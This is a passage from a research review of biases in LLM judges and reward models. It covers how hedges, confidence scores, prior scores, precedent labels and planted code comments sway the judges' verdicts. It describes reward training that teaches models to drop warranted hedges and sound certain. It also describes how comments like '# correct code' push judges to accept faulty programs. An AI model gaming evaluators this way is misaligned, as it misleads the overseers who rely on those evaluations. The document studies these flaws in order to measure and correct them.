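| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
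| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

Four of the five judges accepted correct answers most often when they had no marker, less often when they had a confident one, and least often when they had a hedge. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more correct answers when they contained a hedge. Hedging lowered the acceptance rate by 47 percentage points for the small Llama model but only 3 for the large one. It lowered GPT-4o's rate by 19 points, even though GPT-4o was the newest OpenAI model in the test.

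Hedges changed 19.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts on these answers from correct to incorrect and only 0.4% from incorrect to correct, so random variation between runs can't explain its loss.

Hedges also made GPT-4o reject more incorrect answers, but the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers shrank from 74.8 to 62.3 points. The hedges made the judge stricter with all answers without helping it separate right from wrong. These shifts are clearly errors, because the judge had the reference answer and didn't need to know how confident the writer was.

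#### The same test with people

Lee and colleagues also gave 100 of the answers to nine people, with three judging each version. The people's accuracy was 87.3% with no marker, 87.3% with a confident marker and 87.0% with a hedge. GPT-4o's accuracy on all 2,000 items works out at roughly 90% without markers and 80% with hedges, so hedges seem to have affected people much less. However, the human sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, and people agreed with each other somewhat less about the hedged versions.

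Other studies have found that people do respond to tone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises research in which the raters whose choices train reward models tended to mark down expressions of uncertainty, and people missed more factual errors in assertive text. EMBER's participants could compare each answer with a reference, which probably explains the difference.

### Hedges in comparisons between two answers

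The second part of EMBER has 823 instructions, each with one correct answer and one plausible but incorrect answer. Lee and colleagues tested all nine combinations of confident, hedged and unmarked versions of the two answers, and showed each pair in both orders.

| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Llama-3-8B: accuracy | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | Hedged | 94.1% | 96.2% |
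| No marker | No marker | 77.0% | 93.3% |
| Confident | No marker | 67.4% | 90.9% |
| Hedged | Confident | 52.2% | 90.3% |
| Hedged | No marker | 46.8% | 88.3% |

GPT-4o's judgements varied much less here than in the first part. Confident wording had no advantage over plain wording. A hedged correct answer did slightly better against a confident answer than against a plainly worded one.

Some of the penalty for confident markers may come from clumsy writing. One sample answer in the paper reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", and a judge could reasonably mark that down for its style. About 21% of the hedges are "seems unlikely", "I don't know" or "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a judge could read as a denial or a refusal rather than as doubt about the answer that follows. Lee and colleagues checked that the versions read naturally, and the human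 results suggest that most were clear enough, but a test limited to phrases like "I'm not sure" would reduce this ambiguity.

In another experiment, Llama-3-70B compared answers from a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model to ordinary instructions, where one, both or neither of the answers might be correct. It preferred the stronger model 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to that model's answers, a drop of almost 36 points. The same judge had lost only 3 points on GPT-4's correct answers when it had a reference to check them against. The tasks differ in other ways, but a judge with no reference has more reason to rely on how confident an answer sounds.

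Lee and colleagues tried warning the judge that markers might be deceptive and, separately, asking it to reason step by step. Both remedies reduced the effect without removing it.

### Tests on newer judges

Later studies mostly found the same dislike of hedging, although they tested small open models and reward models rather than the strongest commercial judges.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had two open models assess hedged and confident versions of job interview answers with the same technical content. Llama 70B judged that 7 of 11 confident answers showed at least a basic understanding, and praised 5 of them as exceptional or deeply knowledgeable. It didn't rate any hedged answer as showing clear understanding. The other judge, OLMoE, credited 2 hedged answers with a strong grasp and 5 confident ones with deep knowledge. These counts are small, but the study raises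 a fairness question that EMBER doesn't, because how much people hedge depends partly on their culture, gender and professional training. A judge that penalises hedging may therefore penalise some groups of applicants more than others.

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer and left the incorrect answer unhedged. This lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, by 9.4 points, but it was not very accurate to begin with.

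Skywork-Llama-8B led a public ranking of reward models at the time, yet on school mathematics it scored a hedged correct answer above a direct incorrect one only 26.5% of the time. When both versions were incorrect, it scored the hedged one higher in 0.7% of cases. A judge meant to reward honesty should favour the hedged version there, since a wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning.

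Judges' explanations can also favour an assertively worded answer when their verdicts don't change. Tapwal and colleagues made one of two similar summaries more assertive. Few direct verdicts moved towards that summary, but the researchers classed 48% to 67% of the explanations as aligned with the cue. Asking judges to gather evidence first reduced this share to between 18% and 26%.

### Numerical confidence

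A model can also state its confidence as a number, such as "90% sure". Few studies have directly tested how such numbers affect an LLM judge. EMBER excluded them because earlier research had found that people struggle to interpret them.

The clearest test again used reward models. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of better and worse answers from a standard benchmark and added a line stating confidence in the answer from 0 to 10. They chose the numbers at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They explained the scale in a prompt to the reward model.

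When two copies of the same answer differed only in their confidence score, both reward models consistently preferred the copy with high confidence, whether the answer was the better or the worse one of its original pair. The models also chose the worse answer far more often when it was given high confidence and the better answer was given low confidence.

Only some of these preferences are mistakes. A reward model should favour a high confidence score on a good answer, because the confidence is justified. But the models also favoured high scores on the worse answers, where they should have preferred low ones.

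*One Bias After Another* ran a similar test with the words "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models favoured certain numbers on numerical scales. The researchers recorded which label earned the highest reward for each answer and compared it with whether the model could identify the correct answer. In a well-calibrated reward model, the two should be strongly correlated. The correlation ranged from 0.001 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, so it was fairly weak even at its highest.

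### Confidence passed from one model to another

Some systems pass a model's answer and its confidence to a second model, which checks the work or argues against it. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had two models debate questions about cause and effect and state their confidence. Arguments stated with more confidence were more persuasive. The paper acknowledges that the stated confidence may not be the reason, since a model may be more confident when it has a better argument.

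The study also found 577 cases in which the first model gave a wrong answer with over 90% confidence and the debate corrected it. To isolate the effect of stated confidence, an experimenter would have to change only that and keep the argument fixed.

Instructions can also lead models to favour confident answers. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), the prompt tells each model to pay special attention to the others' confidence scores because they reflect how reliable an argument is. A model that defers to a higher score under this prompt is following the instruction, which makes sense only if the scores do reflect reliability.

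*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) distinguishes two problems with the confidence scores that models share in debate. Models often state high confidence in wrong answers, and even when the scores are accurate, the model receiving them may ignore or misuse them. The researchers therefore train models both to state their own confidence accurately and to use other models' stated confidence.

### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

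Like an author label, a hedge can be fair evidence about an answer the judge can't check, provided that hedged answers are wrong more often. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones.

But in the same study, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random and guess that the less certain one is wrong, we will be correct about 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

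#### The same phrase on different questions

A model could still use hedges in its own consistent way. For example, its answers might be right 80% of the time when it writes "fairly certain" and 50% of the time when it writes "I'm not sure". A judge could then learn what each phrase means for that model. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested seven models for this consistency, using seven sets of questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics.

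The researchers measured how often answers with each phrase were correct on one part of a question set, then used those rates to predict accuracy on new questions. The predictions were off by an average of 8.2 percentage points for new questions from the same set and 17.7 points for questions from a different set. Asking the models for a numerical confidence instead gave an error of 16.6 points.

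The researchers ranked the phrases by accuracy on each set, and even the order changed between sets. The average correlation between rankings was 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relationship. So a phrase that signals a safer answer in law may signal a riskier one in medicine.

More accurate models were generally more consistent, but seven models are too few to show how strong the relationship is. On a different question set, GPT-4o's error was 11.8 points, compared with 24.8 for Mistral 7B. Liu and colleagues asked models to express their confidence in short answers to questions with known solutions, so the results may not hold for hedges in longer, everyday answers.

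#### Recent models and numerical confidence

Newer models still state high confidence in many wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. In one condition, 120 of 167 wrong answers had a stated confidence of about 80 or higher out of 100, and only 15 had one below 50. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all of its answers between 90 and 100, which gives a judge little help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. One possible reason is that stated confidence mostly reflects how committed a model is to its answer, as *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) concludes.

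A model's stated confidence can be close to its accuracy on average without showing which of its answers are correct. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), models wrote proofs for 398 research-level problems in computer science and stated their confidence before a separate verifier checked the proofs. Claude Opus 4.8's calibration error was only about 2 percentage points, but the verifier accepted only about 2% of its proofs. A model could achieve an error that small by stating 2% confidence every time, which wouldn't indicate which proofs were sound. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol from its second-highest effort setting to its highest increased its share of accepted proofs from 15.6% to 18.1%, but also increased its calibration error from 4.3 to 10.8 points.

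### Correctness and usefulness

Whether a judge should consider a hedge depends on what it is judging. The hedge is irrelevant when the judge is checking whether an answer matches a reference. For example, "I'm not sure, but the capital of Australia is Canberra" is as correct as "The capital of Australia is Canberra."

A judge assessing usefulness can take hedging into account, because the hedge is part of what the reader receives. *One Bias After Another* proposes a reasonable order for a judge that can tell right from wrong. Under this order, a direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged incorrect answer and then a direct incorrect one. This allows a small penalty for unnecessary doubt, but never one large enough to put a wrong answer above a right one.

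*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the effect of hedging depends on where the hedges are. In one condition, only an AI partner's mistakes were hedged. People's acceptance of those mistakes fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct contributions hardly changed.

In another condition, the hedges followed the AI's uncertainty, and 69% of them were on mistakes. People's acceptance of correct contributions that the AI had wrongly hedged fell from 87% to 49%. They also accepted slightly more of the mistakes that had no hedge, perhaps because the lack of one reassured them. The differences in this condition were not statistically significant, but they illustrate the risk of badly placed hedges.

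A judge of usefulness therefore needs to assess whether the doubt is justified, which it can't do by looking for hedging phrases. EMBER's experiment with the two OpenAI models partly mixes up the two questions. Adding doubt to every answer from one model, including the correct ones, makes that model less useful, so some loss of preference is fair. But a fall from 58.6% to 22.8% seems excessive for a change that added no errors.

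The simplest approach for a developer is to ask the model for separate verdicts on whether the claims are correct and whether the stated confidence fits the evidence. Ideally, the model sees the claims without hedges for the first verdict.

### The incentive to sound certain

A model trained on scores from a reward model or an LLM judge gradually learns to produce answers that score higher. If the scores penalise hedging, the model can raise its score by dropping hedges without becoming more accurate.

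In an invented scoring example, one judge prefers direct wording for all answers, as the reward models in *One Bias After Another* usually did. A second judge follows the order the paper recommends.

| Answer | First judge's score | Second judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and correct | 10 | 10 |
| Hedged and correct | 7 | 7 |
| Direct and incorrect | 3 | 0 |
| Hedged and incorrect | 2 | 3 |

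With the first judge, the direct version always scores higher, so the model does best by never hedging, however unsure it is. With the second, a model with probability p of being right can expect 10p points for a direct answer and 7p + 3(1 − p) for a hedged one, so hedging scores higher whenever p is below 50%. Both judges deduct 3 points for hedging a correct answer, but the incentive changes because the second also gives a wrong answer 3 points fewer when it is stated directly.

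Leng and colleagues tested the incentive by training small models. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B when it answered directly. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | CommonsenseQA: calibration error | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: calibration error | TruthfulQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 20.8 points | 71.8% | 46.1 points | 41.1% |
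| Rewards, no requests for confidence | 17.3 | 76.4% | 42.5 | 46.5% |
| Rewards, with requests for confidence | 22.2 | 77.5% | 54.8 | 44.1% |
| Same, with a corrected reward model | 12.1 | 77.1% | 39.9 | 47.0% |

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary reward training worsens calibration, but for this model and style of answering, it reduced the calibration error on four of the six datasets. The error grew on five of the six when some training prompts asked for a confidence score and the original reward model received it. This fits their explanation well, because a preference for high confidence scores can only influence training if the answers contain them. The results therefore don't directly show what happens to hedges in ordinary prose.

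To correct the reward model, Leng and colleagues trained it further on copies of answers with high and low confidence scores. They trained it to prefer the high score on better answers and the low score on worse ones. The method needs no new human labels because it reuses existing preferences between answers. However, it treats the less preferred answer as one that deserves low confidence, which works poorly if people disliked the answer for its style rather than because it was wrong.

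*One Bias After Another* instead removed the hedging signal from the reward models' internal activations. The researchers compared the activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, then subtracted the part that distinguished them. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer fell from 22.6 points to roughly zero, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct incorrect one 68.1% of the time, up from 26.5%. The researchers didn't train a new model with the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether such a model would hedge when it should.

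## Earlier scores and verdicts shown to the judge

Some systems have a language model revise its text until a judge passes it, and the judge's prompt can still contain the score from the previous round. Others have a stronger model check the label from a weaker classifier. In both cases, the later verdict is a useful check only if the judge doesn't just copy the earlier one.

### Twenty answers under three prompts

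Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how an earlier score affects eight judges. GPT-5.2, which was not one of the judges, wrote 20 answers, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The judges scored every answer from 0 to 5 under three prompts. The first gave no information about the answer's history. The second labelled the answer a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a random prior score below the pass mark of 4.0.

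With each prompt, each judge scored the same 20 answers 100 times at each of four temperature settings, for a total of 8,000 calls. Because the calls covered so few answers, the real uncertainty for Claude 4.5 Sonnet is much larger than the margin of error of about 0.05 points that the published figures imply if every call counts as independent evidence.

To estimate how much the average effect depended on the choice of answers, Kapetanovic and colleagues drew five answers at random from each category, allowing repeats, and recalculated it. Over 10,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the results for Claude ran from −1.14 to −0.25, or about 0.45 points either side of the midpoint. Testing more answers would narrow this range, though making more calls on the same answers would hardly change it.

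| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to 0.00 | −5.7 |
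| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

The changes are measured from the first prompt to the third. Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, two of them only just. Llama 3.1 8B shows no detectable effect, and its rise in acceptance is also within the margin of error.

The effect doesn't shrink steadily with size in the Llama family, since the 8B model shifted no more than the 70B one. On general estimation questions, however, *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that larger models and reasoning models were less affected.

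Scores near 5 have more room to fall than to rise, which could exaggerate a downward effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 60 combinations of judge and answer whose average score without metadata was between 3.0 and 4.5. Fifty of these averages fell with metadata, and the mean change across all 60 was −0.23, so the upper limit of the scale can't fully explain the drop.

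The average change was −0.05 for code review, compared with −0.28 to −0.34 for the other categories. Five answers are too few to explain the difference, and they provide little evidence of how judges treat earlier scan results on real code.

### Whether the number acts as an anchor

If the number itself pulls the judge's score towards it, showing the judge an earlier score of 3 should lower its score less than showing it a 1, and showing it a 5 should raise its score for a middling answer.

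Kapetanovic and colleagues' results might instead be explained by judges marking down anything that had once been rejected, whatever the earlier score. All their prior scores were below the pass mark, so the metadata always implied that an earlier version had failed. The attempt number in the third prompt may also have had some effect.

One of Kapetanovic and colleagues' follow-up tests seems to favour the rival explanation. They had GPT-4.1 score a piece of creative writing, either without metadata or with a prior score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9, and recorded the probability of each possible first digit of the new score. Without metadata, the first digit had a 93% probability of being 5. With any of the prior scores, it was 4 almost every time. They describe this as a threshold-like response, in which the presence of the metadata matters but the size of the prior score hardly does.

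However, the first digit is a crude measure. The average score with a prior was 4.36, so the judge was using decimals, and a higher prior score could have raised its score from 4.2 to 4.5 without changing the first digit. The researchers also chose this text because it showed a strong effect. Calling it a revision without giving a prior score lowered the average from 5.00 to 4.80, nearly a third of the total fall to 4.36.

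The size of the prior score clearly mattered in another test, where GPT-4.1's score for a summary rose by an average of 0.27 points for each additional point in the prior score. A straight line with this slope, calculated from the published averages, gives a score of about 3.4 for a prior of 1.0 and 4.2 for a prior of 3.9. The score without metadata was 4.25, so a prior of 3.9, just below the pass mark, had almost no effect.

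The judge may have penalised rejected work more heavily when the earlier score was lower, which would produce this slope. A uniform penalty for rejection would not, because 1.0 and 3.9 are both failing scores. When the researchers told the judge to ignore the metadata, the slope disappeared but the average score still fell by 0.46 points, so the number and the implied rejection may both have contributed.

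Testing prior scores above the pass mark would help separate the two explanations. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) compares low and high numbers on general estimation questions, using 10 and 65, as on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. Kapetanovic and colleagues also suggest a prompt with the same layout but an irrelevant number in place of the score.

### Scores above and below the judge's own

Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, asked three models to review 98 health research papers and rate them from 1 to 4, using the criteria of the UK's national assessment of university research. The prompt said that another model had already scored the paper, and the researchers varied that score across the same scale.

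In the main test, with Llama 3.1 8B, the supplied and final scores had a correlation of 0.32, and they matched in 31.9% of cases. A model that ignored the supplied score would match it in exactly 25% of cases, since each paper received all four scores in turn. In the other tests, the match rate was as high as 48.4%.

Preiss and Yang also report that models became more accurate when they were shown the human experts' score. Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 84.4%. Any pull towards the correct answer would raise accuracy, so this doesn't show that the model assessed the papers better.

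The evidence from the small model is weaker. Its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 55.1%, as 69 wrong scores became correct and 51 correct ones became wrong. A pull towards the right score can't explain the new errors, so some of the corrections may also be random variation.

The prompt told the model to treat the supplied score as a starting estimate and depart from it only if the paper gave substantial evidence, so following the score was not a mistake. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave no such instruction, although their metadata looked genuine.

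The supplied score also affected the written reviews. When Llama 3.1 8B corrected a score that had been too low, its review usually shifted more towards the paper's strengths than when the score stayed too low. A reader might take the more positive review as independent support for the new score, even though both changed after the model saw the supplied score.

### A second opinion on 441 messages

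Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested earlier verdicts on 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. People had classified each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, Llama-3-8B, had labelled 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly.

GPT-4.1 first rechecked the 222 errors. It corrected 21.6% of them without seeing the old label, 23.0% when the prompt described the task as a revision but omitted the label, and 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label. The revision wording had little effect by itself. GPT-4.1 repeated 65.8% of the old errors even without seeing the label, which means many of these messages were hard to classify or had debatable human labels.

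For the other 219 messages, the researchers replaced the correct old label with a wrong one chosen at random. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without a label, it switched 17 (10.2%) to the suggested wrong category. GPT-4.1 classified each message only once per prompt, so a few of these changes may be random variation between runs, but chance would not easily explain a fall in accuracy this large.

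These results show the effect a wrong label can have, but not whether showing the old labels would make the system worse overall, because every label in the test was wrong and the classifier's real labels were right about half the time. Without the labels, GPT-4.1 was no better than the old classifier, with 215 correct verdicts out of 441 compared with 219.

The published percentages also show that GPT-4.1 and the old classifier disagreed on 128 messages. GPT-4.1 was right on 48 of them, the old classifier on 52 and neither on 28. A judge given these figures would have reason to give the old label some weight. But if the judge is needed to catch the old classifier's errors, showing it the label defeats part of the purpose.

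### Step-by-step reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies with GPT-4.1. In one prompt, they asked the model to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. In the other, they told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The first test used a single summary, with 100 calls without metadata and 400 with it for each remedy.

| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Change | Rise in score per extra point in the prior |
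|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Step-by-step reasoning increased both the overall fall and the influence of the prior score's size. The output format may have limited the benefit of reasoning, since the format listed the score before the rationale. If GPT-4.1 followed that order, it chose the score before writing most of its analysis. Reasoning also made its replies only about 50 tokens longer on average.

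With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but showing metadata still lowered the judge's score by about as much as before. The warning also raised the score without metadata, so the scores with metadata came closer to the original 4.25. A developer who looked only at the scores with metadata might conclude that the warning had removed half of the effect.

The warning worked better on the compliance messages. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of correct verdicts.

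| Prompt | Old errors corrected (of 222): no label | With wrong label | Other messages correct (of 219): no label | With wrong label | Total correct (of 441): no label | With wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48 | 25 | 167 | 150 | 215 | 175 |
| Step by step | 82 | 50 | 149 | 137 | 231 | 187 |
| Warning | 66 | 50 | 163 | 163 | 229 | 213 |

Wrong labels reduced GPT-4.1's correct verdicts by 40 with the standard prompt, 44 with step-by-step reasoning and 16 with the warning. Step-by-step reasoning raised the number of correct verdicts both with and without labels, so it helped the model do the task but not resist the label. Even with the warning, seven correct verdicts in the second group changed to the suggested category, though other changes in that group cancelled them out.

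The message test is stronger evidence than the test on one summary, but both used the same judge, and the messages came from a single company. Neither remedy has enough support to recommend it without first testing it on the task in question.

Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is a more reliable solution. If the earlier score contains useful information, the developer can combine it with the new one afterwards and control how much it counts. Suppose two judges would independently score an answer 3 and 4, but the second is shown the first score and moves 27% of the way towards it. The second score becomes 3.73, and the average falls from 3.5 to about 3.37. The first judge accounts for 63.5% of the average instead of half, and the two judges seem to agree more than they do.

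### Decisions recorded on similar cases

A judge may also see verdicts on other items. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, studied models that decide refund and claim requests. Each prompt contained a written policy, a request and three similar past cases. The researchers changed the recorded decisions on all three cases from "deny" to "approve" and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

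In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its advertised co-operative mode. The customer had played for three hours, over the two-hour limit for a guaranteed refund, so the decision was discretionary. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six runs when the past cases were marked "deny" and in all six when they were marked "approve".

Across 65 requests under nine paraphrased public policies, the change raised approvals by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. On policies written for the study, it raised them by 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Earlier verdicts therefore influence newer models as well as the older ones that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested.

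Yao and colleagues chose requests on which DeepSeek gave mixed decisions when shown no past cases, so the effect would probably be smaller on an ordinary workload. But Luna decided 45 of the public-policy requests the same way in all six runs without past cases, and changing the recorded decisions still shifted its approvals of those requests by 27.2 points. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar role for uncertainty when models make numerical estimates, citing research in which models resisted anchors when they were confident, even if they were wrong.

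Following past decisions can be sensible, because they show how an organisation uses its discretion. In a separate DeepSeek run, their effect was 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but only 9 when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. This pattern is reasonable, because a judge should give more weight to closer precedents. Following past decisions becomes a problem when they are wrong or conflict with the written rules.

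The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions removed, DeepSeek approved 26.2 percentage points fewer requests when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. A weak request may look worse beside three strong ones. The effect was about as large for requests that human annotators would have approved as for those they would have denied, so it was not simply a correction of lenient decisions.

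*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) reports an earlier experiment with a similar design, using search results. Models rated moderately relevant documents after seeing either irrelevant or highly relevant ones. According to Yao and colleagues, the models gave the documents lower scores after highly relevant ones. Seeing an earlier verdict can therefore move a model's judgement closer to that verdict, while seeing the item that received it can move the judgement further away.

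Earlier verdicts in a conversation can shift a model's next judgement in either direction. *AMEL* (2026) found that models moved towards the positive or negative tone of earlier turns when that tone matched the correct judgement of the new item, and away from it when it didn't. A developer who scores a series of unrelated items can avoid both effects by starting a new conversation for each one.

### Majority opinions and scores in the same reply

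Strong LLM judges seem less susceptible to a bare claim about what most people think. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, added a sentence such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better" to comparisons where B's answer was worse. They tested five LLM judges from 2026 and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text.

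An effect counted as a bias only if its 95% interval, after subtracting rerun noise, lay entirely above five percentage points. None of the five LLM judges met this threshold, but five of the eight decision models did. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6% of its verdicts beyond noise, while two decision models built from it changed 26% and 27%. A claimed majority of 90% influenced every decision model more than a claimed majority of 60% did.

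This finding is compatible with the results on prior scores. The reference to a majority was an unsupported claim about the public, whereas a score in the metadata looks like part of the judging process. The models and tasks also differed.

Text written by other AI agents can affect judges less predictably. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had judges rate identical answers with and without the surrounding discussion between agents. The discussion raised some judges' ratings and lowered others', so a developer can't correct for it by adjusting every judge's ratings by the same amount.

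Even when the prompt contains no earlier scores, a judge that rates several qualities in one reply can see the scores it has already given. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that essay ratings produced this way partly reflected a shared overall impression. Asking for each rating in a separate call halved this overlap, though the paper describes the finding as exploratory. Separate calls cost more, but they let the judge rate the argument, for example, without seeing its score for grammar.

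## Comments, names and unused functions inside code

A developer can leave an earlier score out of the prompt, but the code itself also contains cues. An LLM judge reads comments, variable names and unused functions along with the rest of the code, even though they don't affect what the program does.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested how much such cues affect a judge's decision about whether a program is correct. They collected 200 problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go) from AtCoder's beginner programming contests. For each problem, they picked one correct and one incorrect solution at random from the submissions. The incorrect solutions ran but gave wrong answers, so their faults weren't obvious. They also removed all the original comments.

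### Six changes to one function

This invented function counts how many scores reach a pass mark. An incorrect version might use `>` instead of `>=`, which would leave out scores equal to the pass mark.

```python
def count_passes(scores, mark):
    passes = 0
    for score in scores:
        if score >= mark:
            passes += 1
    return passes
```

The table applies the study's six changes to this function.

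| Change | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Expert comment | `# A senior engineer wrote this, so the count is always right.` |
| Beginner comment | `# A first-year student wrote this, so the count may be wrong.` |
| "Correct code" comment | `# correct code` |
| Wrong-task comment | `# Finds the average of all scores above the mark` |
| Random names | `scores` becomes `qLwTzRbVnKxYpDfGhJmCsAeU`, and the other variables get similar names |
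| Unused function | A working function for calculating factorials, which nothing calls |

The study used ten templates each for the expert and beginner comments. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote two or three wrong-task comments for each program. The unused functions were correct solutions to other contest problems. The researchers compiled the altered programs to check that they still worked.

Six judge models, all from 2024 or early 2025, then read each task and program, reasoned in writing and answered "correct" or "incorrect". None could run the code.

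### Which way the verdicts moved

The "correct code" comment made judges more likely to accept both correct and incorrect programs. In C++, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on correct programs from 89.5% to 94.8% and lowered its accuracy on incorrect ones from 58.4% to 49.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 65.2% to 81.8% on correct programs and fell from 79.3% to 63.5% on incorrect ones.

The next table averages the published results over the five languages. The first row gives accuracy with no cue, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. Accuracy on incorrect programs is the judge's recall.

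| Change | GPT-4o: correct programs | GPT-4o: incorrect | Gemini 2.0 Flash: correct | Gemini 2.0 Flash: incorrect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 59.5% | 79.7% | 65.2% | 66.0% | 79.4% |
| "Correct code" comment | +6.3 | −11.0 | +8.4 | −9.9 | +16.2 | −16.8 |
| Expert comment | +1.3 | −2.1 | +1.2 | −0.3 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| Random names | −0.3 | −4.5 | +3.8 | −7.2 | +5.3 | −10.0 |
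| Wrong-task comment | −24.5 | +17.2 | −15.5 | +9.4 | −17.5 | +5.8 |
| Beginner comment | −5.2 | +6.3 | −3.0 | +4.0 | −12.4 | +6.2 |
| Unused function | −4.3 | +1.0 | +3.6 | −2.4 | −0.1 | −2.1 |

Wrong-task comments had the largest effect on GPT-4o. In Java, they cut its accuracy on correct programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. Its overall accuracy across the five languages understates this effect, falling only from 73% to about 69%, because the comments also made it reject more incorrect programs.

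Expert comments had little effect. A shift of 1.5 points on 200 programs is only three programs, and the direction varied between judges. This is surprising because the expert templates also include claims that the code is correct, such as "guarantees a correct solution". The judges may have treated "correct code" as a label that someone added after checking the program, and the longer expert comments as boasting, but the study doesn't test this.

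The beginner templates have a similar problem. They include a warning that the code may not work, so the results can't show how a judge would respond to the author's experience alone. Shahriar and colleagues tested this with descriptions outside the code.

Moon and colleagues also didn't include a placebo, such as a comment giving a file number, so some of each shift could come from adding any comment. That can't be the whole explanation, because different comments moved the verdicts in opposite directions.

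### Whether larger judges resist less

Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust than smaller ones and may sometimes be more susceptible. Wrong-task comments changed accuracy by an average of 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 19.1 for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 11.7 for Llama 3.1 8B.

However, the smaller models started with much lower accuracy on correct programs. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only about 21% of them with no cue and less than 5% with wrong-task comments. It therefore lost more than three-quarters of its correct acceptances, while GPT-4o lost 28%. In each family, the larger model lost a smaller share.

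The same problem affects comparisons for the "correct code" comment. GPT-4o already accepted 86.5% of correct programs, so its accuracy on them couldn't rise by the 26.8 points that Llama 3.1 70B gained.

### What two judges' explanations looked like

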